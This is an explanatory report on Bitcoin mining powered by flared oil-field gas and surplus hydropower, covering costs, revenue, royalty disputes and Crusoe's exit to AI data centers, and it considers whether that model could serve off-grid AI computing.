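# Bitcoin mining on flared gas and remote hydropower as a precedent for off-grid computing

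## What is stranded energy, and why did Bitcoin miners seek it out?

Stranded energy is gas or electric power that cannot reach a paying customer because there is no pipeline or power line with enough capacity. The two kinds relevant here are the natural gas that comes up with the oil at oil wells and the surplus power that a remote dam can generate when its river is high. Bitcoin miners, who run computers around the clock to earn a digital currency, sought out both. Miners in China moved to dams, and from about 2018 miners in North America trucked containers of computers to oil fields.

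The best-known of the oil-field companies was Crusoe, based in Denver, which has since turned to building data centers for artificial intelligence. Its change of business suggests that AI computing might also move to energy sources off the public grid. Whether AI computing can do so depends on why the energy was cheap and which features of Bitcoin mining made it unusually well suited to using that energy.

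### Gas that nobody buys

Many oil reservoirs also hold natural gas, called associated gas, which comes up the same well as the oil. Oil from a remote well is fairly easy to sell because a truck can carry it away. Gas takes up far more space for the same energy, so selling it normally requires a pipeline, a processing plant, and a buyer. Where any of these is missing, operators often burn the gas at the well, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gas flaring by fossil fuel producers rose in 2025, World Bank says* (2026) explains. This practice is called flaring, and it uses an open flame or a combustor. Operators could avoid wasting the gas by closing the well, but they would lose the oil they drilled for. They could also pump the gas back underground, but this is rare because neither companies nor governments have made it a priority, according to The Examination's *Companies are burning off more gas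 from oil fields* (2026).

Crusoe's *A New Technology For Flare Mitigation*, a sales presentation on the New Mexico legislature's website, lists many mundane reasons why a well might have no outlet for its gas. Badlands may make it hard to lay pipe, a landowner may refuse to sign a right-of-way, a compressor station may have trouble, the local pipes may be full, or the well may be exploratory, so that nobody yet knows whether a pipeline would be worth building. Some of these problems last as long as the well does, and others clear up in weeks. Even a well with a pipeline can have stranded gas. In July 2021, oil companies in North Dakota flared 10% of the gas they produced, above the state's 9% limit, because several processing plants were offline, according to Argus Media's *Bitcoin miners help US oil producers cut flaring* (2021).

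The World Bank (2026), which tracks flaring by satellite, values the gas that oil producers flared in 2025 at $54 billion and puts the one-off cost of ending routine flaring at $70–100 billion. On those figures the investment would pay for itself in about two years, which seems doubtful. The $54 billion presumably prices the gas as if it had reached a market, which it has not. The World Bank attributes continued flaring to weak regulation, scarce capital and missing infrastructure, and says that the technology is ready.

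### Surplus power at remote dams

A hydroelectric dam can generate the most power in the wet season, when its reservoir fills. Demand in a mountain valley does not rise with the rain, so the operator has to send the extra power elsewhere by transmission line. If the line is full, the operator releases water past the turbines without generating electricity. Because the extra water is free, the operator is better off selling the power at almost any price than spilling the water.

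Building a bigger line is the obvious remedy, but it has the same problem as the pipeline. Ibañez and Freier (2023), in *Can Bitcoin Stop Climate Change?*, a review of research on mining and energy, note that transmission lines cost a great deal up front, get congested, and lose energy in proportion to their length. A line sized for the wettest months would also be partly idle the rest of the year. They add that mining in China followed the seasons, and that in 2016 it reduced curtailment (the deliberate waste of power that a plant could have produced) in Yunnan province. They rely on an earlier work for the Yunnan claim and give no volumes, so it shows that the practice existed but gives little indication of its size.

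### What a Bitcoin mine does

Bitcoin is a ledger of payments shared by thousands of computers, with no company in charge. New payments enter it in batches called blocks, and miners compete to add the next block by guessing numbers. A miner combines a summary of the proposed block with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a fixed formula whose output looks random. If the output falls below a set target, the miner adds the block and collects 3.125 new bitcoins plus the fees on the payments in it. If not, the miner changes the number and tries again.

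Miners have no shortcut for finding a winning answer, so they can only guess faster. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) puts the network's hashrate, the number of guesses per second, at close to 800 quintillion, or about 480 sextillion guesses for each block. Checking a winning answer takes a single calculation.

Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, Bitcoin's software resets the mining difficulty so that a new block keeps arriving every ten minutes on average. As a result, if every miner doubled the number of machines, the network would still pay out the same number of bitcoins, but the miners' power bills would double.

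Miners long ago replaced ordinary computers with ASICs, which are chips built for a single calculation and can't be used for anything but mining. Most miners also join a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' work and shares out the rewards, because a miner working alone can wait a long time between rewards. At the average efficiency and network hashrate that Cambridge Judge Business School reported for June 2024, a one-megawatt mine would have found a block about once every three and a half months. The pool's server sends each mine a template of the next block. The mine sends back guesses that meet an easier target than a valid block requires, and the pool uses these as evidence of how much work the mine has done and pays it accordingly.

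Bitcoin miners compete mainly on the price of electricity. Three manufacturers supply more than 99% of the machines, so miners have access to much the same hardware, and a bitcoin sells for the same price wherever it was mined. The 49 mining firms in the Cambridge Judge Business School survey paid a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity, which made up more than 80% of their cash operating costs. A miner who finds power at half that price has an advantage that rivals cannot match by buying better chips.

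### Sending out the result instead of the energy

Moving gas requires a pipeline and moving power requires a high-voltage line, and either can cost more than a small or temporary source will earn back. A Bitcoin mine uses the energy on site and sends out only a small amount of data. Crusoe offered its well sites a satellite link of 25 megabits per second, about what a household might use for video, with a delay of about 600 milliseconds each way. That delay would ruin a video call, but it takes up only roughly a thousandth of a mining round, which lasts ten minutes on average.

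Miners and stranded energy suited each other mainly because mining doesn't require carrying gas or power to a customer, whereas most other uses of the gas do. A World Bank book, *Financing Solutions to Reduce Natural Gas Flaring and Methane Emissions*, modeled six of these other uses, including piping the gas to an existing network, compressing it, liquefying it, and generating electricity for use elsewhere. It excluded Crusoe's method as too niche. Only one of the six, generating power for the oil company's own use on site, needs no outside buyer, and an oil field can use only a limited amount of power.

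Mining also suits these sites because the equipment fits in shipping containers and a mine can be almost any size, as Ibañez and Freier point out. A mine can stop at a moment's notice, which helps at a well where the gas comes and goes. Each guess is independent of the last, so a power cut destroys no work, just as someone rolling dice for a six loses nothing by taking a break.

Ibañez and Freier's account relies partly on industry reports and interviews with people in the business. Mining is interruptible in the sense that an outage loses the miner no work, but it does lose the miner income, while the machines keep ageing and their purchase price still has to be recovered. Ibañez and Freier also mention that very small mines that often disconnect may receive lower payments from their pools. The savings on energy have to be large enough to cover the cost of the idle hours.

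Most miners stayed on the grid. Cambridge Judge Business School estimated that off-grid sources supplied 8.1% of the industry's power in June 2024, or 1.23 gigawatts (GW), and that gas which would otherwise have been flared supplied 3.3%, or 507 megawatts (MW). The flared-gas estimate is rough, because only three of the 44 firms that answered the question (6.8%) used such gas, and the sample leans heavily towards the United States. It is safer to read the 507 MW as several hundred megawatts.

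### How much power the flares could supply

The World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) gives a world total of 167 billion cubic meters for 2025, the third yearly rise in a row and the highest level since 2019. Turning that into electric power takes three steps:

1. A cubic meter of gas holds about 39 megajoules of heat, the value that Cambridge Judge Business School uses. The year's flaring therefore released about 6.5 trillion megajoules, or 1,810 terawatt-hours (TWh) of heat.
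2. An engine turns only part of the heat into electricity. At an efficiency of 35%, the yield is about 630 TWh.
3. A year has 8,760 hours. Spread evenly over them, 630 TWh is a steady 72 GW.

The 35% is an assumption, and a fairly cautious one: Cambridge Judge Business School used 44% in its own calculations, which would give about 90 GW. The gas may also be richer than the formula supposes, because associated gas often contains heavier fuels than methane. As a check, Down To Earth's *Nine countries responsible for 83% of global gas flaring in 2025* (2026) passes on the World Bank's rule of thumb that a billion cubic meters can generate around four billion kilowatt-hours. That makes 670 TWh, or 76 GW. (The World Bank's web page for the tracker attaches the same four billion kilowatt-hours to all 167 billion cubic meters. This must be a slip, as it would imply engines that waste 99.8% of the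 heat.)

So the flares could in principle have powered the whole Bitcoin network three times over. The network was using about 190 TWh a year in December 2025, according to a preliminary Cambridge estimate reported in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. Going by the 507 MW figure, miners used less than 1% of the energy available from flares.

One reason is that the 72 GW is spread across many sites. The World Bank's *Tackling small-volume gas flares could cut millions of tonnes of carbon emissions*, which uses data from 2021, counts more than 10,000 flaring sites, about 93% of which burn less than five million cubic feet a day. The gas industry measures volume in Mcf, or thousands of cubic feet, and one Mcf holds roughly a million British thermal units of heat. At 35% efficiency, a flare of 1,000 Mcf a day could support about 4 MW of computers, and one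 of 5,000 Mcf a day about 21 MW.

Tiny flares burn less than half of the gas. Sites below five million cubic feet a day account for only a third of the emissions from flaring. If volume follows emissions, and if the pattern of 2021 still holds, some 9,300 small sites could supply 24 GW in total, or 2.6 MW each, while the remaining 700 or so would average nearly 70 MW. *Financing Solutions to Reduce Natural Gas Flaring and Methane Emissions* attributes 53.8% of the world's volume to 2,358 mid-sized flares, which burn between one and ten million cubic feet a day. Its analysts think capture projects at flares below one million are unlikely to pay unless a developer can cluster several together.

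Ecuador shows how small flares stay stranded. Most of its people live in the west, but many of its small flares are east of the Andes, where about 90 sites burn a combined 54 million cubic feet of gas a day, or roughly that. This is equivalent to around 230 MW in total, or an average of about 2.6 MW per site.

The supply is also often temporary. Crusoe offered its service in situations such as late pipelines, gas plants under repair and wells drilled ahead of any pipeline, which end when the infrastructure catches up. The opening of the Matterhorn Express pipeline in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico helped cut American flaring by 7% in 2025. A miner counting on that gas would have lost it to a better customer. But Nnimmo Bassey, whose foundation works with communities in the Niger Delta, told The Examination that some flares there have burned for decades.

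Russia, Iran and Iraq account for half of world flaring, and the United States flares about 5 billion cubic meters, the Los Angeles Times reports. Crusoe and its competitors did most of their work in the United States, where all the flares combined could support only about 2 GW by the same calculation.

### Where a data center meets an official

An off-grid site gets its power from its own generator or dam and has no connection to the public electricity grid. A behind-the-meter site gets power from generation on the customer's side of the utility meter, with or without a grid connection. The two overlap, and people often confuse them. Ibañez and Freier note that a mine beside a wind farm is typically behind-the-meter and still on the grid. A mine at a gas well with no power line is off-grid. Routine oversight means the permits, reporting and inspections that apply to a site whether or not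 anyone has complained about it.

An ordinary data center is subject to routine oversight at five main points. The rules differ between countries and between US states, so the table gives only the general pattern.

| Point of contact | With a grid connection | Off-grid |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnection | The utility studies whether its lines can carry the load, and so learns the site's location and size before the machines start | Disappears |
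| Power-plant approval | A public body approves the large plants that feed the grid | Depends on size: a small generator often falls below the threshold, a large plant may not |
| Air permit | Applies mainly to backup generators | Remains, and matters more, because the engines run all the time; a dam burns no fuel |
| Land use | Local officials decide on zoning and construction | Remains, where the locality has such rules |
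| Statistical reporting | The utility's sales figures include the site's consumption | Mostly disappears, unless a government surveys operators directly |

Going off-grid reduces oversight mainly by removing the interconnection process. A utility cannot supply a 20 MW customer without knowing about it, and it has good reason to keep records for billing. Air-permit and land-use requirements still legally apply to an off-grid operator, but both processes usually begin with the operator's own application. If the operator does not apply, no utility is involved that might notice.

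Oil wells have some contact with officials that the table leaves out. States such as North Dakota limit flaring, so an oil company has to account for its gas. Crusoe bought the gas at a set delivery point on the well site, which created a basis for royalties and taxes. An oil regulator or a tax office could therefore learn that a well's gas had been sold, but the sale record alone would not describe the buyer's engines or computers.

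Satellites wouldn't help much either, because they detect flames, and a miner's generator burns the gas inside an engine. In the World Bank's flaring figures, a new off-grid mine would therefore most likely appear only as a smaller flare.

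## How does a Bitcoin mine at a gas well work, and when does it pay?

A Bitcoin mine at a gas well can make money by earning bitcoins and by using gas that might otherwise force the oil company to close the well. The second benefit is easy to overlook because it appears in the oil company's accounts. In late 2026, with mining revenue near record lows, keeping the well open can be worth far more than the bitcoins.

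### From the separator to the antenna

An oil well brings up a mixture of oil, water and gas, which flows into a closed steel vessel called a separator. The gas rises to the top, the water settles at the bottom, and the oil drains into tanks for a truck to collect. If there is no pipeline to take the gas away, a line normally carries it from the separator to the flare. The miner adds a branch to that line to supply the mine and usually leaves the flare in place to burn any gas the mine can't use.

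Droplets of liquid in raw gas foul engines, hydrogen sulfide (common in some fields) corrodes them, and heavier fuels such as propane and butane can ignite too early in the cylinder. Operators pass the gas through a scrubber that catches the liquids, remove hydrogen sulfide where there is enough to cause damage, and steady the pressure with a regulator. If the gas contains a lot of the heavier fuels, they can chill it to condense some of them, or run the engine below full power.

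The engine turns a generator. Small sites mostly use piston engines because small turbines waste more of the gas. The Colorado Sun reported in 2022 that Renegade Oil & Gas, a small Colorado producer, used a V-8 engine fed by a well about 400 feet away. Its mine was a metal box slightly larger than a portable toilet. At a field in northern Colorado, Crusoe's standard module was one generator powering two large trailers.

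The container holds racks of ASICs, electrical gear, network equipment and fans. Almost all the electricity ends up as heat, so cooling is a large part of the design. In a Texas summer, cooling takes a significant share of the power, and machines that overheat slow down or shut down, according to Permian Basin Oil and Gas Magazine's *Bit by Bitcoin* (2024). The internet link is the simplest part, and Renegade's mine used a modem and an antenna.

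An off-grid mine is the only customer of the engine at the well, and the engine can stall if hundreds of machines start at once. Operators therefore start the machines in stages. On a public grid, demand from thousands of other customers would smooth out such a sudden change.

### When the gas comes and goes

The flow of gas from a well varies from hour to hour, and a mine built for the peaks would have idle machines much of the time. Operators therefore usually build for a flow that the well can sustain and flare the excess. If the flow drops, they can switch off some machines and keep the others running.

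At D90 Energy's wells in Jackson County, Colorado, this compromise still left some gas to be burned. The field was flaring all its gas, 105,000 Mcf a month or about 3,450 Mcf a day, when its current owner bought it in early 2021. By the summer of 2022, D90 had six Crusoe modules. At Crusoe's stated minimum of 300 Mcf a day each, they would use at least 1,800 Mcf a day, or about half the 2021 volume. The owner told The Colorado Sun that flaring had fallen by 75% and that Crusoe had played a key role. That July, an environmental group filmed gas still burning in combustors beside Crusoe's units. The owner said that the site already had as many modules as it could take, and that pumping the remaining gas back underground would have to wait for permission.

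A shale well often loses more than half its flow in the first year or two, so a mine that fits a new well may be too big within a year. Operators can connect several wells to one mine, or install several modules and remove them one at a time as the flow falls. Crusoe typically stayed at a site for one to three years, and Cully Cavness, its co-founder and president, said the company was prepared to leave if a pipeline arrived.

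Moving the containers takes less time than agreeing where to put them. XCL Resources, an oil company in Utah whose pipelines could carry only part of its gas, told Hart Energy that it began negotiating with Crusoe in late 2022 and had equipment running by the following May. XCL's president, Blake McKenna, liked the arrangement partly because the company could drill at the edge of an oil basin without paying for a pipeline. He said the arrangement made new wells more likely. A mine can therefore lead a company to produce some of the gas that the mine uses.

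The cost of an outage depends on whether the operator may flare. If so, the operator flares the gas while a mechanic fixes the engine, and only the miner loses income. Colorado bans flaring unless the state grants an exception, so a broken engine there can force the operator to close the well, and the lost oil is worth much more than the lost bitcoins.

### What 300 Mcf a day earns

Cavness told Colorado's oil and gas commission in 2022 that a module needs at least 300,000 cubic feet (300 Mcf) of gas a day, which contains roughly 300 million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. A generator that uses 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour (34% efficiency) would produce 30,000 kilowatt-hours a day from that gas, or a steady 1.25 MW.

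How much mining 1.25 MW can power depends on the machines' efficiency. Miners measure this in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy a machine needs to make a trillion guesses. Fairly modern machines need about 20 J/TH, so 1.25 MW can power 62,500 trillion guesses a second, or 62.5 petahashes per second (PH/s).

Hashprice, the revenue a miner can expect per day for each unit of hashrate, converts this into money. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* calculates it by multiplying the reward for each block by the number of blocks a day, dividing by the network's total hashrate, and multiplying by the price of bitcoin. The network pays out 450 new bitcoins a day, and fees add 0.61%. Dividing this total by the hashrate of 1,038,600 PH/s in BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives 0.000436 bitcoins per PH/s per day, or about $25.70 at CoinLab's bitcoin price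 of $58,918 on November 30, 2026.

The module would therefore earn about $1,606 a day, or $5.35 per Mcf of gas. Earning one bitcoin would take 37 days and 11,000 Mcf of gas.

With older machines that need 30 J/TH, the same gas supports only 41.7 PH/s. Revenue falls to $1,071 a day, or $3.57 per Mcf. Both figures are somewhat high because they leave out downtime, the power used by fans and the mining pool's fee.

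Whether $5.35 is a good return depends on what else the gas could earn at that particular well. If the only alternative is the flare, the answer is nothing. In West Texas it can be less than nothing: local prices fell below zero more than once in 2024, so producers had to pay someone to take their gas. (Permian Basin Oil and Gas Magazine places these prices at Henry Hub, which is in Louisiana. The West Texas trading point is Waha.)

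Gas producers in Appalachia have pipelines but sell at a discount. Ganesh Sakshi, the finance chief of Mountain V Oil and Gas, told the magazine that producers there get 80 cents to a dollar per Mcf less than the New York exchange price. If that price were $3, for example, a producer would receive $2.00 to $2.20, and a miner would have to pay as much.

The miner also has to pay for engine repairs, site visits and the internet link. Suppose these cost $15 per megawatt-hour, or $1.50 per Mcf of gas. Before equipment costs, the newer machines would then clear $3.85 per Mcf with free gas, and the older ones $2.07. With gas at $2 per Mcf, the newer machines would clear $1.85 and the older ones 7 cents.

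At the other extreme, the World Bank's valuation of the world's flared gas works out to about $9 per Mcf. An owner who could sell gas at that price would have no reason to offer it to a Bitcoin miner in late 2026.

### The bad year of 2026

Hashprice has swung widely over the past year, and mining revenue per Mcf has moved with it.

| Date | Hashprice ($ per PH/s per day) | Revenue per Mcf at 20 J/TH | Revenue per Mcf at 30 J/TH |
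|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, average | about 48 | $10.00 | $6.67 |
| June 2026, average | 30.37 | $6.33 | $4.22 |
| End of August 2026 | 39.33 | $8.19 | $5.46 |
| November 30, 2026 | about 25.70 | $5.35 | $3.57 |

The first three hashprices come from monthly reviews by Luxor, a mining-pool operator: *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (Harper and Farahani, 2025), *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series — June 2026* (Harper, Dorey and colleagues, 2026) and *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series — August 2026* (the same team, 2026). CoinLab calculated the last one, so it may not be strictly comparable. It is below $27.74, the lowest daily figure Luxor had recorded by June.

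The main cause of the autumn slump was the price of bitcoin, which fell about 24% in November, its worst month since June 2022, according to The Block's *Bitcoin flirts with $60,000 after worst month since June 2022* (2026). The price recovered to about $61,000 on December 1, but at that level the newer machines' revenue would rise only to $5.54 per Mcf.

When the price of bitcoin falls, miners with expensive power switch off and mining difficulty drops. The remaining miners then earn more bitcoins, which should partly offset the lower price. This happened on November 14, when difficulty fell by 9.13%. But on November 27 difficulty rose by 7.61%, which immediately cut every miner's income in bitcoins by about 7%.

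A new site looks like a poor investment at these prices. The investment firm CoinShares, as reported by Frances in *Bitcoin News Today*, estimates that mining infrastructure costs $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or about $0.9–1.25 million for the 1.25 MW module. The estimate presumably excludes the mining machines, and also the gas engine, since most miners use the grid. With free gas and the running costs assumed above, the newer machines would clear about $420,000 a year, so paying back the infrastructure alone would take two to three years, about as long as Crusoe's longer stays. At the October 2025 hashprice, it would have taken about a year.

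Once a mine is built, its owner can't get back the money spent on the engine and containers, so it makes sense to keep running as long as revenue covers gas and upkeep. If the gas is free, revenue still covers upkeep, even for the 30 J/TH machines.

Ryan Dusek, a commodity risk adviser, told Permian Basin Oil and Gas Magazine that a producer selling to a miner gets a constant price for the life of the agreement. But the miner's revenue varies, so the producer still bears the risk that the miner will become unable to pay. A miner with 30 J/TH machines who had agreed to pay $3 per Mcf would have cleared about $2 per Mcf after upkeep in October 2025, and would have been losing nearly $1 per Mcf by the end of November 2026.

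### Why Renegade bought old machines

Ed Ingve, the owner of Renegade, had never bought cryptocurrency when he began mining in September 2021. He bought 34 used ASICs at about $600 each, $20,400 in all. Each made 13.5 trillion guesses a second. The Antminer S19 XP, a top machine of the kind Crusoe used, made 140 trillion and cost about $10,000, so the same total hashrate in new machines would have cost Ingve roughly $33,000.

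Ingve saved about $12,000 by using old machines instead of new ones, but they used far more energy. Their speed matches the Antminer S9, which needed about 100 J/TH, nearly five times as much as the S19 XP. All 34 would have drawn about 46 kilowatts, compared with 10 kilowatts for the new machines. At $45 per megawatt-hour, the median price in the Cambridge Judge Business School survey, the extra electricity would have cost $39 a day and used up the saving in less than 11 months. Ingve kept the saving because his gas was essentially free.

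The same reasoning explains why old machines are cheap. At the hashprice of November 30, a 30 J/TH machine earns about $36 for each megawatt-hour it uses, so a miner who pays $45 per megawatt-hour loses money by running it. CryptoPotato's *Legacy Bitcoin Miners Face Cash Crunch* cites a CoinShares estimate that 15–20% of the world's machines were already running at a loss when hashprice was $28–30. Mark Zalan, who runs the mining company GoMining, says in Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Miners Hammered Again as Price Rout Squeezes Margins* that owners of old equipment are suffering most. This applies to miners who pay for power, while those with free gas can use the slump to buy old machines cheaply.

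Free gas favors old machines only when there is more gas than the mine can use, as at Renegade, whose machines needed about 11 Mcf a day. Where the gas supply or the engine's capacity limits the mine, efficiency matters. In the 300 Mcf example, the newer machines earn $535 a day (about $195,000 a year) more than the older ones from the same gas and engine.

At the November 30 hashprice, the 34 machines at Renegade's mine would now earn about $12 a day, which would hardly pay for someone to drive out and check the engine.

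### Keeping the lease alive

Ingve had a better reason to mine. In the United States, the owner of oil and gas in the ground, whether a private person or a public body, usually leases the right to extract it to an oil company in return for a royalty, which is a share of the revenue. The lease typically lasts for a fixed number of years and then for as long as the wells produce. If production stops for too long, the company loses the lease.

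One of Ingve's wells was on land leased from Colorado's State Land Board, which takes land back if the tenant stops using it. The well lost its outlet for gas when Occidental Petroleum shut down a local pipeline system. Colorado's rules didn't allow him to flare the gas, so he faced closing the well and then losing the lease. Burning the gas in an engine let him keep pumping oil and avoid the state's stricter financial requirements for idle wells. He estimated that at the wells where he had put mines, the oil was worth about ten times as much as the gas.

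A mine that loses money on its own can therefore still be worth running for the oil company if it keeps a good well open. That explains why Ingve was planning a third unit in the summer of 2022, even though bitcoin had fallen from $65,000 to about $21,000 and Adams County had sued over one of his mines.

### Who owns the gas, the engine and the coins

The oil company and the miner can divide the business in several ways, and each division raises a different question about royalties.

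| Arrangement | Gas entering the engine | Engine and machines | Coins | Royalty on the gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner buys the gas (Crusoe) | Miner | Miner | Miner | A share of the sale price |
| Oil company gives the gas away | Miner | Miner | Miner | Probably none, as with flared gas |
| Oil company pays the miner to take the gas | Miner | Miner | Usually the miner | Open to dispute |
| Oil company mines for itself (Renegade's first mine) | Oil company | Oil company | Oil company | Depends on the lease, as no sale sets a price |
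| Joint venture | Varies | Shared | Shared | Hardest to predict |

Crusoe's version was the simplest for an oil company. Crusoe bought the gas at below-market rates, supplied all the equipment and kept the bitcoins. The mineral owner's share of that low price was still more than the owner had earned when the gas was flared.

In 2021, Ryan Morgan, an energy lawyer at Steptoe & Johnson, discussed for Hart Energy how royalties apply to gas used for Bitcoin mining. If the oil company sells the gas, the lease's normal terms apply. If it gives the gas away, he argued, it should owe no more than it did when it was flaring. A joint venture, in which the oil company receives some of the coins or owns part of the mine, is more difficult. Morgan thought courts would probably treat this like a sale to an affiliated company, so the oil company would have to justify the value it put on the gas. If it claimed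 the gas was worthless, it would have to show that the mine could not survive while paying for it.

The result of that test changes over time. On the figures above, a mine with 20 J/TH machines could have paid several dollars per Mcf for gas in October 2025 but far less a year later.

Payment in coins also complicates royalties, because bitcoin's price changes quickly. Morgan described a bitcoin worth about $35,000 when the miner earned it on June 21, $29,500 when it reached the oil company on June 23, and $32,200 when the company sold it on June 25. A 20% royalty on that coin could be $7,000, $5,900 or $6,440, depending on which date the contract uses.

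### Hobe Minerals v. Bonanza Creek

In the third arrangement, the oil company's payment to the miner can become evidence against the oil company. Hobe Minerals' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2023), filed in a Denver court, concerns two leases in Weld County, Colorado, that the family company had granted to the oil producer Bonanza Creek. Bonanza drilled eight wells, sold the oil, flared all the gas and paid no royalties on the gas. It told the state that a pipeline would cost $5 million. The state then prohibited the flaring, and by early 2022 Bonanza had closed all eight wells.

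Bonanza later reopened the wells with the help of a Bitcoin miner. By Hobe's account, Bonanza paid the miner a seven-figure sum to move trailers of machines from well to well, and each well produced only while the trailers were there. Bonanza recorded the gas as sold and paid Hobe tiny royalties on it. Hobe says the wells ran about 15% of the time, close to the one-eighth expected if a single set of trailers served eight wells.

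Combined oil output fell 90%, from about 42,900 barrels a month to 4,250, according to Hobe's figures. Running a well 15% of the time would by itself cut output by 85%. Some of the remaining drop may be ordinary decline, because Hobe compares the later months with an average that includes the wells' first and most productive years.

One of the wells, Mustang B11, averaged 5,945 barrels of oil and 10,283 Mcf of gas a month before it closed. The gas came to 338 Mcf a day, just enough for one Crusoe module. At the prices in Bonanza's 2017 drilling application, $50 a barrel and $2.50 per Mcf, the oil was worth about $297,000 a month and the gas about $26,000, a ratio similar to Ingve's ten to one. Hobe argues that Bonanza could have put a mine at every well and produced oil full time.

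Paying a miner a seven-figure sum to burn its gas could make sense for Bonanza because even the reduced oil output would bring in about $2.5 million a year at $50 a barrel. The leases were also valuable because the state had approved 160 wells in the eight drilling units and Bonanza had drilled only eight. Hobe claims that the whole purpose was to keep the leases and that the mining was a ruse.

Hobe's legal argument rests on two lease conditions. The first is that the wells must produce in "paying quantities", with revenue above costs, and Hobe counts the payments to the miner as a cost. The second is that the leases end if sales stop for 12 months. At Mustang B11, sales stopped in October 2021 and production resumed in November 2022, which Hobe says was too late. At another well, Bonanza reported 175 barrels for October 2022, just inside the limit, but Hobe alleges that Bonanza reported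 them only after Hobe sent notice that the time was up.

These are one side's claims. The complaint was still the only pleading on file a month later, when the law firm Reed Smith discussed the case in *Opportunities and considerations for gas-to-crypto projects*. The firm advised oil companies to get the agreement of everyone with a stake in the well before starting to mine, because standard leases don't account for mining.

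A Canadian court has since permanently barred Persist Oil and Gas from mining bitcoin at a gas compressor site in Alberta, on 3.14 acres leased from Roy Flowers, according to Blakes' *court issues permanent injunction against bitcoin mining on oil and gas lease*. The lease allowed any use "necessary for the exploration, development and production" of oil and gas. Persist argued that mining was necessary because without it the company would have to stop producing gas whenever prices were low, much the same reason Ingve gave in Colorado.

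Alberta's Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 2026 and upheld a permanent ban on mining at the site. As Bankes (2026) explains in *Bitcoin Real Property Law*, the judges accepted that the 1999 lease could cover new methods of extracting or processing gas, but held that Bitcoin mining was a separate business. The ruling concerns surface use and does not decide whether mining can keep an American mineral lease in force. An oil company in Persist's position can still mine if the landowner agrees to it in the lease, presumably for a higher rent.

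## What did Crusoe build at oil fields, and why did it sell the business?

Crusoe built mobile Bitcoin mines at oil fields in seven US states and Argentina, and said it had deployed more than 425 of them by March 2025. That month it agreed to sell the business to NYDIG, a Bitcoin company in New York, because AI had become Crusoe's main source of revenue. Flared gas was also too scarce and too scattered to power the data centers that AI customers wanted.

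### From a hike to 125 data centers

Chase Lochmiller and Cully Cavness founded Crusoe in 2018. They recall in *Powering the Future of AI, Responsibly* (2025) that the team began as the two of them on a long hike. They wanted to put data centers where energy is produced, instead of bringing power to data centers.

Argus Media reported that by the autumn of 2021, Crusoe had 44 data centers, each about the size of a shipping container, in North Dakota, Montana, Wyoming and Colorado. Crusoe had planned to add 16 more by the end of that September, which would bring its gas use to almost 10 million cubic feet a day. China had just banned mining, and Cavness said this made more machines available to American companies.

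Crusoe's customers included several large oil companies. Equinor, Norway's state-controlled producer, sold Crusoe gas and gave it space on a well pad until Equinor sold its North Dakota acreage in 2021. Devon Energy, Kraken and Enerplus were also customers, and Crusoe worked with ExxonMobil in Montana and North Dakota.

An oil company risked little in such a deal because Crusoe supplied all the equipment. In 2021, North Dakota lawmakers added a tax credit for companies that installed systems like Crusoe's. Crusoe also told customers that its engines released less methane than a flare.

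In October 2022, Crusoe (2022) announced that it had bought the operating assets of a competitor, Great American Mining. The purchase added more than 10 MW of capacity, about 4,000 ASICs, 24 employees and a workshop in Louisiana. Crusoe now had about 125 data centers in the field and about 300 employees, and could use about 20 million cubic feet of gas a day.

Those figures work out to 160 Mcf a day for each data center, although Cavness had told Colorado's regulators that a module needs at least 300. Crusoe probably counts each trailer as a data center. Two trailers shared a module's generator, so each would need about 150 Mcf a day, and the 125 data centers would make up about 60 modules.

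### The D90 field in Jackson County, Colorado

D90 Energy's field is in a high valley near Walden. Trucks take the oil away, but there was no way to transport the gas. D90's president, Dan Silverman, told the state's oil and gas commission in March 2022 that "there is just no infrastructure within 60 miles of this basin," according to The Colorado Sun. The field was probably the largest source of flaring in Colorado when the investment firm Fulcrum Energy Capital Funds bought it in early 2021.

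D90's field produced 3,450 Mcf of gas a day from 53 wells at 36 locations, an average of about 65 Mcf per well or 96 Mcf per location. The average location therefore produced less than a third of the gas one module needed. Crusoe could work there only where D90 had an unusually productive well or could pipe gas from several wells to one place. Cavness said that flares big enough for a module were rare in Colorado, which helps explain why Crusoe, a Denver company, did so much of its business in North Dakota and Montana.

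Burning their minimum of 1,800 Mcf of gas a day, the six modules would have generated about 7.5 MW, but Fulcrum's reported 75% cut in flaring amounts to nearly 2,600 Mcf a day. The modules may have burned more than the minimum, or the wells may have produced less gas than before. D90 was also adding generators to power its own equipment, although it was still waiting for permits for more.

The commission granted D90's request for a temporary exception to Colorado's flaring ban, on the condition that flaring would stop as D90 added generators and mining modules. D90 also wanted to drill about seven new wells a year for three or four years, but first it had to find a use for the gas it already had. Silverman told the commission to expect "a lot more Crusoe modules" in the first couple of years.

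D90 planned to eventually pump gas back underground, which would also push more oil out of the rock. It therefore needed Crusoe for only a few years, as did companies waiting for a pipeline.

### What NYDIG bought

Crusoe and NYDIG announced the sale on March 25, 2025. Crusoe (2025) reported more than 425 data centers, with over 250 MW of capacity, in Colorado, North Dakota, Montana, Wyoming, New Mexico, Utah, Texas and Argentina. NYDIG (2025) said it was buying over 270 MW of power equipment at more than 20 sites in those seven states and in a joint venture in Argentina. About 135 employees would move to NYDIG. The companies did not disclose the price or the fleet's hashrate, as The Energy Mag's *NYDIG Set to Expand Hashrate after Acquiring Crusoe's Bitcoin Mining Assets* (2025) noted.

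If Crusoe had exactly 20 sites, 270 MW would average 13.5 MW per site, nearly twice the size of the D90 operation. It had more than 20, so the true average was somewhat lower, but by 2025 a typical Crusoe site was still a small power station with a dozen or more trailers around it.

Crusoe said that the business had kept nearly 22 billion cubic feet of gas from being flared in seven years. That is about 0.4% of the 5,900 billion cubic feet that the world flared in 2025 alone, or about an eighth of what the United States flares in a year.

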